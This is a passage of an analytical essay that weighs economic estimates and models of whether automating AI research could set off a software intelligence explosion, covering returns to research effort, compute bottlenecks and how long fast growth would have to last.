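In these estimates, a field can progress faster and still have lower returns. Computer vision improved more than twice as fast as SAT solvers, yet its estimated returns are less than half as high, because the number of people working on it grew much faster. These figures are weak evidence for any particular value of *r*, though. For instance, Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling for SAT solvers by combining Moore's law with a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They call all four results tentative, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the estimate for chess.

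In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable range for *r*. According to Tadepalli, they divided rates of efficiency progress in several domains by the growth of research inputs and got values from 1 to 4. They assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, and almost all of their range then implies an explosion. But their method uses the same shortcut that overstated the returns in chess. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used computer vision to estimate *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

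### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's own paper, from October 2026, questions an assumption behind all these figures. The law of motion measures research effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, both for students and for large numbers of copies of a mediocre AI system.

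He therefore divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Progress in AI affects research through capability and efficiency. Capability, in his sense, is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute delivers on those tasks, so it rises when AI does them better as well as when it does them with less compute. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on one kind limits research overall.

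In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. Without efficiency gains, more capable AI has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. Each condition has its own version of *r*, which must exceed 1, and the smaller *r* determines the long-run result.

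Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92, by that of research effort, 0.86. These are continuous rates, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is very close to the threshold, and it is sensitive to how he combines his sources. He gives half the weight to the falling compute cost of running models at a fixed score on a science test. He gives a sixth to the part of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that does not depend on scale, which is only 0.09 a year. If that component were dropped and the other weights scaled up, the efficiency returns would be about 1.26.

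Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software and the rest to more compute. Based on his estimate of how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before.

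Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The estimate is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, but it relies on a distribution of long tasks based on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Starting the fit at one hour would lower the returns to about 1.4. The median across the simulations is also only 2.01, because several of the central values behind the 3.45 estimate lie towards the favourable end of their ranges.

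Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the uncertain inputs. In 56 percent of them efficiency returns exceeded 1, and in 85 percent capability returns did. An explosion occurred in the 49 percent where both exceeded 1. He warns that this figure is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Different weights or ranges would change it considerably.

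A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The disputed measurements of algorithmic progress therefore matter a great deal to the argument, but they supply only the numerator of a ratio.

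### The trouble with counting research effort

The denominator is less reliable than its small share of Tadepalli's uncertainty suggests. Erdil and colleagues give several reasons. Discoveries in neighbouring fields and better equipment, including the computers on which researchers run experiments, may also contribute to progress. Doubling a research budget may not double the useful effort, because the additional researchers may be less productive than the existing ones. It is also unclear whose work to count. For a chess program, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing.

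Even the long series behind the claim that ideas are getting harder to find has this weakness. When Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, they could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The number of researchers and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. If λ were zero, the data would give no reason to think that ideas had become harder to find. It is much more likely that research does matter and that the number of researchers is a poor measure of it. Erdil and colleagues add that similar criticisms apply to the other industries, and cite a 2021 critique by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, which argues that the result for Moore's law changes under other reasonable measures of effort. The *r* of 5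 for chips is uncertain for the same reason.

For language models, the choice of how to measure research effort can determine whether the estimated *r* is above or below 1. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. At his rate of efficiency progress, this gives an *r* of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23 percent a year, which gives an *r* of 4.4 at the same rate of progress. Counting the compute used for experiments as part of the effort raises its growth to about 3.2-fold a year and lowers *r* to 0.8. Tadepalli's simulations cover company staff and the measure that includes experiments, but not the sector-wide count.

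None of the three is clearly right. Company headcounts include people who do no research, and many new employees were presumably already doing AI research elsewhere, so these counts may exaggerate the growth of research effort. The sector-wide count includes many people who contribute little to frontier models. Tadepalli's staff figures begin in late 2022, but three of his four sources on efficiency cover roughly the decade from 2012. If the field grew more slowly in that decade than the companies have since, dividing the older progress by the newer hiring makes the returns look too low.

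## Bottlenecks, intelligence and how long growth must last

Even a reliable estimate of *r* above 1 would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and their discoveries may make machines cheaper without making them much more intelligent. Thorstad's remaining premises concern these obstacles and how long fast growth would have to last.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

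Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. An algorithm has many component processes. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of them but not the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. When a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the general formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 0.9, making those parts ten times faster makes the whole only 5.3 times faster. Making them a hundred times faster makes the whole 9.2 times faster, and no further speedup of those parts can raise that above 10.

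The formula applies to a fixed algorithm, but researchers can also replace the algorithm with one that has different components. For example, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 29 in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Thorstad also suggests that algorithms may already be close to the best achievable performance, since people have worked on search and neural networks for a very long time. The measurements weaken this suggestion somewhat. Neural networks were already decades old in 2012, yet by Gundlach and colleagues' fairly low estimate, the compute needed at the 2023 frontier fell about 3,360-fold after that. A field's age is therefore a poor guide to how much it can still improve. Past gains don't show how much improvement remains either, because progress can stay steady until shortly before it reaches a limit. Byrnes guesses that,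 beyond the Transformer, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, which fits Thorstad's suggestion better.

Both sides of this debate accept that limits exist. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take the possibility of an explosion very seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

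Thorstad's examples of physical limits come from chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect slower hardware progress, but they are less relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition does not use additional chips. A fixed stock of chips still creates bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the next model, and adds human labour for whatever AI cannot do. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, new internet text will probably not appear fast enough to sustain even today's pace, although models can also learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics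 and coding.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for experimental compute. With more labour, companies might design better experiments or choose more carefully which ones to run. But they would still have to test the ideas eventually, and the tests may need a lot of compute.

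Whitfill and Wu use an elasticity of substitution, σ, to express how easily research labor can replace compute. If σ is below 1, the available compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, that *r* exceeds 1.

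The estimate of σ uses 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. The first model gives σ = 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing to progress.

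The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company spent on research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs in the second model, a constant. The same training-compute figures also appear on both sides of the second regression, so its very close fit is not reassuring. The first model uses better data, but controlling for training compute completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if that model were correct.

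How much compute limits progress depends heavily on what researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is informative enough, the same compute can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed advantage like this does not remove the ceiling. More efficient algorithms do not remove it either, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, noting that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases. Scale-dependent gains are a reason for pessimism, because an innovation that matters most in large models may show little benefit in a small test.

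### Tasks that resist automation

The maximum speed-up in Thorstad's nine-tenths example rises as the remaining tenth shrinks. If AI takes over nine-tenths of that tenth, it goes from tenfold to hundredfold. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research in general along these lines. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress.

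Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their model has two feedback loops. Discoveries in one research sector help other sectors, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where some quantities in the model become infinite.

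This simulation result is a good reply to Thorstad's claim that a fast and sustained process requires the strong assumption that "all major bottlenecks" may be overcome. The bottlenecks do not all have to disappear at once, as long as they recede fast enough. But the result is conditional, and the simulation also covers hardware and the wider economy, so it does not show that software alone would be enough. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

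AI companies report that automation is advancing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Google reports using AI to some degree in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas.

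These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster by the formula above. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

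Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common either view is, since 182 people received invitations and ten of the participants came through personal connections and referrals.

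### Cheaper models and smarter models

Thorstad's fifth reason for doubt is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers have been improving. His main evidence is a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad reports that in each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

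The strength of this evidence depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, because every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten. The same record is therefore linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning, and it is unclear which measure corresponds to intelligence.

Thorstad also infers too much from the word "sublinear". He writes that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence requires capacity to grow faster than exponentially. That is true if intelligence rises with the logarithm of capacity. But if it rises with the square root of capacity, which is also sublinear, exponential growth in capacity still produces exponential growth in intelligence, at half the rate.

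Thorstad invites advocates to supply a measure of performance that has risen exponentially. The obvious candidate is METR's time horizon, first published the year after his paper came out. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is roughly sevenfold growth a year. Each year, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold and algorithms have improved several-fold, so the horizon may well have grown more slowly than effective compute, but it has still grown exponentially. But Thorstad could reasonably ask for an argument that a machine that can handle tasks ten times as long is ten times as intelligent.

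Thorstad adds in a footnote that scaling laws relate a model's loss to its inputs by a power law, which on the leading versions falls short even of the proportionality that Chalmers needs. The returns can be very small. If the reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is compute, halving it would take about a million times more compute. As Thorstad says, the laws also allow for bottlenecks, because making a model larger does not remove the error caused by too little training text. But loss is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. It cannot fall below a floor, and a small drop in loss may come with a large change in what a model can do.

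Ho and colleagues' measurement does little to weaken Thorstad's premise, because it tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A model that reaches a given loss with a thousandth of the compute is no better at predicting text than the model it matches, and calling it a thousand times more intelligent would repeat the mistake of equating intelligence with transistor counts. Developers can use the saved compute to train a larger model, but the scaling law then determines how much better it gets.

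Efficiency could still drive an explosion by a different route, if reducing the compute needed to run AI means more AI researchers. Ho and colleagues, however, measured the compute needed to train a model. The two can fall at different rates, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, while the compute for running a model depends mainly on the parameters. If effective data doubles every 10 months and effective parameters every 30, the training compute needed for a given performance halves every 7.5 months, but the size of the model, and so roughly the compute needed to run it, halves only every 30.

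Chan and colleagues make a related distinction between gains in running efficiency, which give a company proportionally more automated researchers, and gains in training efficiency, which give it more capable ones. It is unclear how many additional researchers a more capable one is worth. Existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, so they may not apply directly to the size of an automated workforce.

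That workforce could be very large even without further progress. Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens OpenAI's computers can generate in a day, about 10^13, by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces when doing a day's worth of research. This gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

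### Whether copies count as researchers

In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer recent philosophical criticism of the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety but much easier to support and less vulnerable to the objections. They also offer evidence from machine learning for the strong version, and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

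An important quantity in the model is γ, which links effective compute to research effort. If γ is 1, doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers for practical purposes. In the notation of the law of motion, research effort is then proportional to *A*^γ on fixed chips, and

growth rate ∝ *A*^(γλ − β).

Growth accelerates if γ × *r* is greater than 1. The earlier threshold of *r* > 1 is the special case where γ = 1, which Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default.

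One reader of the draft objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two researchers. Human colleagues bring different training and ideas, whereas identical copies have the same blind spots, and a company staffed by clones of one engineer would be prone to groupthink. The reader also pointed out that exponentially more compute seems to produce only linear gains in a model's accuracy. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on many tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He added that new hires come from a limited pool of talent and get weaker on average as a company expands, while copies of an excellent engineer stay excellent and can retrain or develop new ideas. He was confident that γ is approximately 1.

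The reply works well for the first few copies, as the critic granted. It is much less convincing for millions of copies, and it assumes that the AI is as flexible as a good human researcher. Tadepalli's doubt that many mediocre systems can replace one outstanding researcher also applies here. However, Chan and colleagues note that if numbers cannot make up for quality, an improvement in quality may be worth more than a proportional increase in numbers.

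Small departures from γ = 1 matter when *r* is close to the threshold. With Erdil and colleagues' median estimate of *r* for computer vision, 1.44, growth still accelerates if γ is above about 0.7. Their estimate for linear programming, 1.08, requires γ above 0.93, and their estimate for chess, 0.825, requires γ above 1.2.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson misquoted some of these estimates in the draft. They gave the lower end of one interval as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and *r* for linear programming as 1.51. When the same reader pointed this out, Kirk-Giannini acknowledged the misprint and said he had meant to use the simpler of two sets of estimates in Erdil and colleagues' paper. The draft had mixed the two sets, since its figure of 1.58 for reinforcement learning came from the more complex analysis. The simple estimate is 1.66. All these central values are above 1, so the corrections do not overturn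 the argument. But simple estimates can greatly overstate *r*, as the one for chess did.

### How long growth must last

A constant halving time means exponential growth. At eight months per halving, efficiency improves a thousandfold in about six years and eight months, which is very fast, but the proportional growth rate stays constant. This growth is in efficiency, not intelligence itself, and it happened while companies were adding researchers and compute. Thorstad's requirement is that intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, which the measured trend does not show.

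Chan and colleagues calculate how progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. They use an *r* of about 1.4, the average of estimates from three areas of AI research, and assume that training efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

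The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. Two of the three underlying estimates have 90 percent intervals that extend below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that *r* may be overestimated because some of the measured gains may have depended on the rapid growth in compute over the period. The time required depends on the starting pace too. If the first doubling took eight months, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years.

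Training time may be a more serious problem. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling lasts about two weeks, but they report that frontier training runs can currently take three months or more. Better algorithms speed up research only once a company has an improved system running. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training, or shorten it by making training faster, though it is unclear how much either would help. Ord argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers can no longer shorten the training cycle, which makes growth towards infinity at a finite date somewhat less likely.

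A shorter burst may still be enough to matter. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 percent probability that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their model accounts for how close algorithms are to fundamental limits. Three years of algorithmic progress at an eight-month halving time is about a 23-fold gain in efficiency, far less than several orders of magnitude in intelligence. But if the burst began with systems already as good as human researchers, it would leave governments and companies a third of the time they expected to prepare for what came next. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but a rapid change large enough to affect safety as credible.

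Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against a burst of this kind. As he concedes, diminishing research productivity matters less over a short distance, and distant physical limits would not stop such a burst. He separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Of his five reasons, bottlenecks are the most relevant to the weak hypothesis. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent even a one-year burst.
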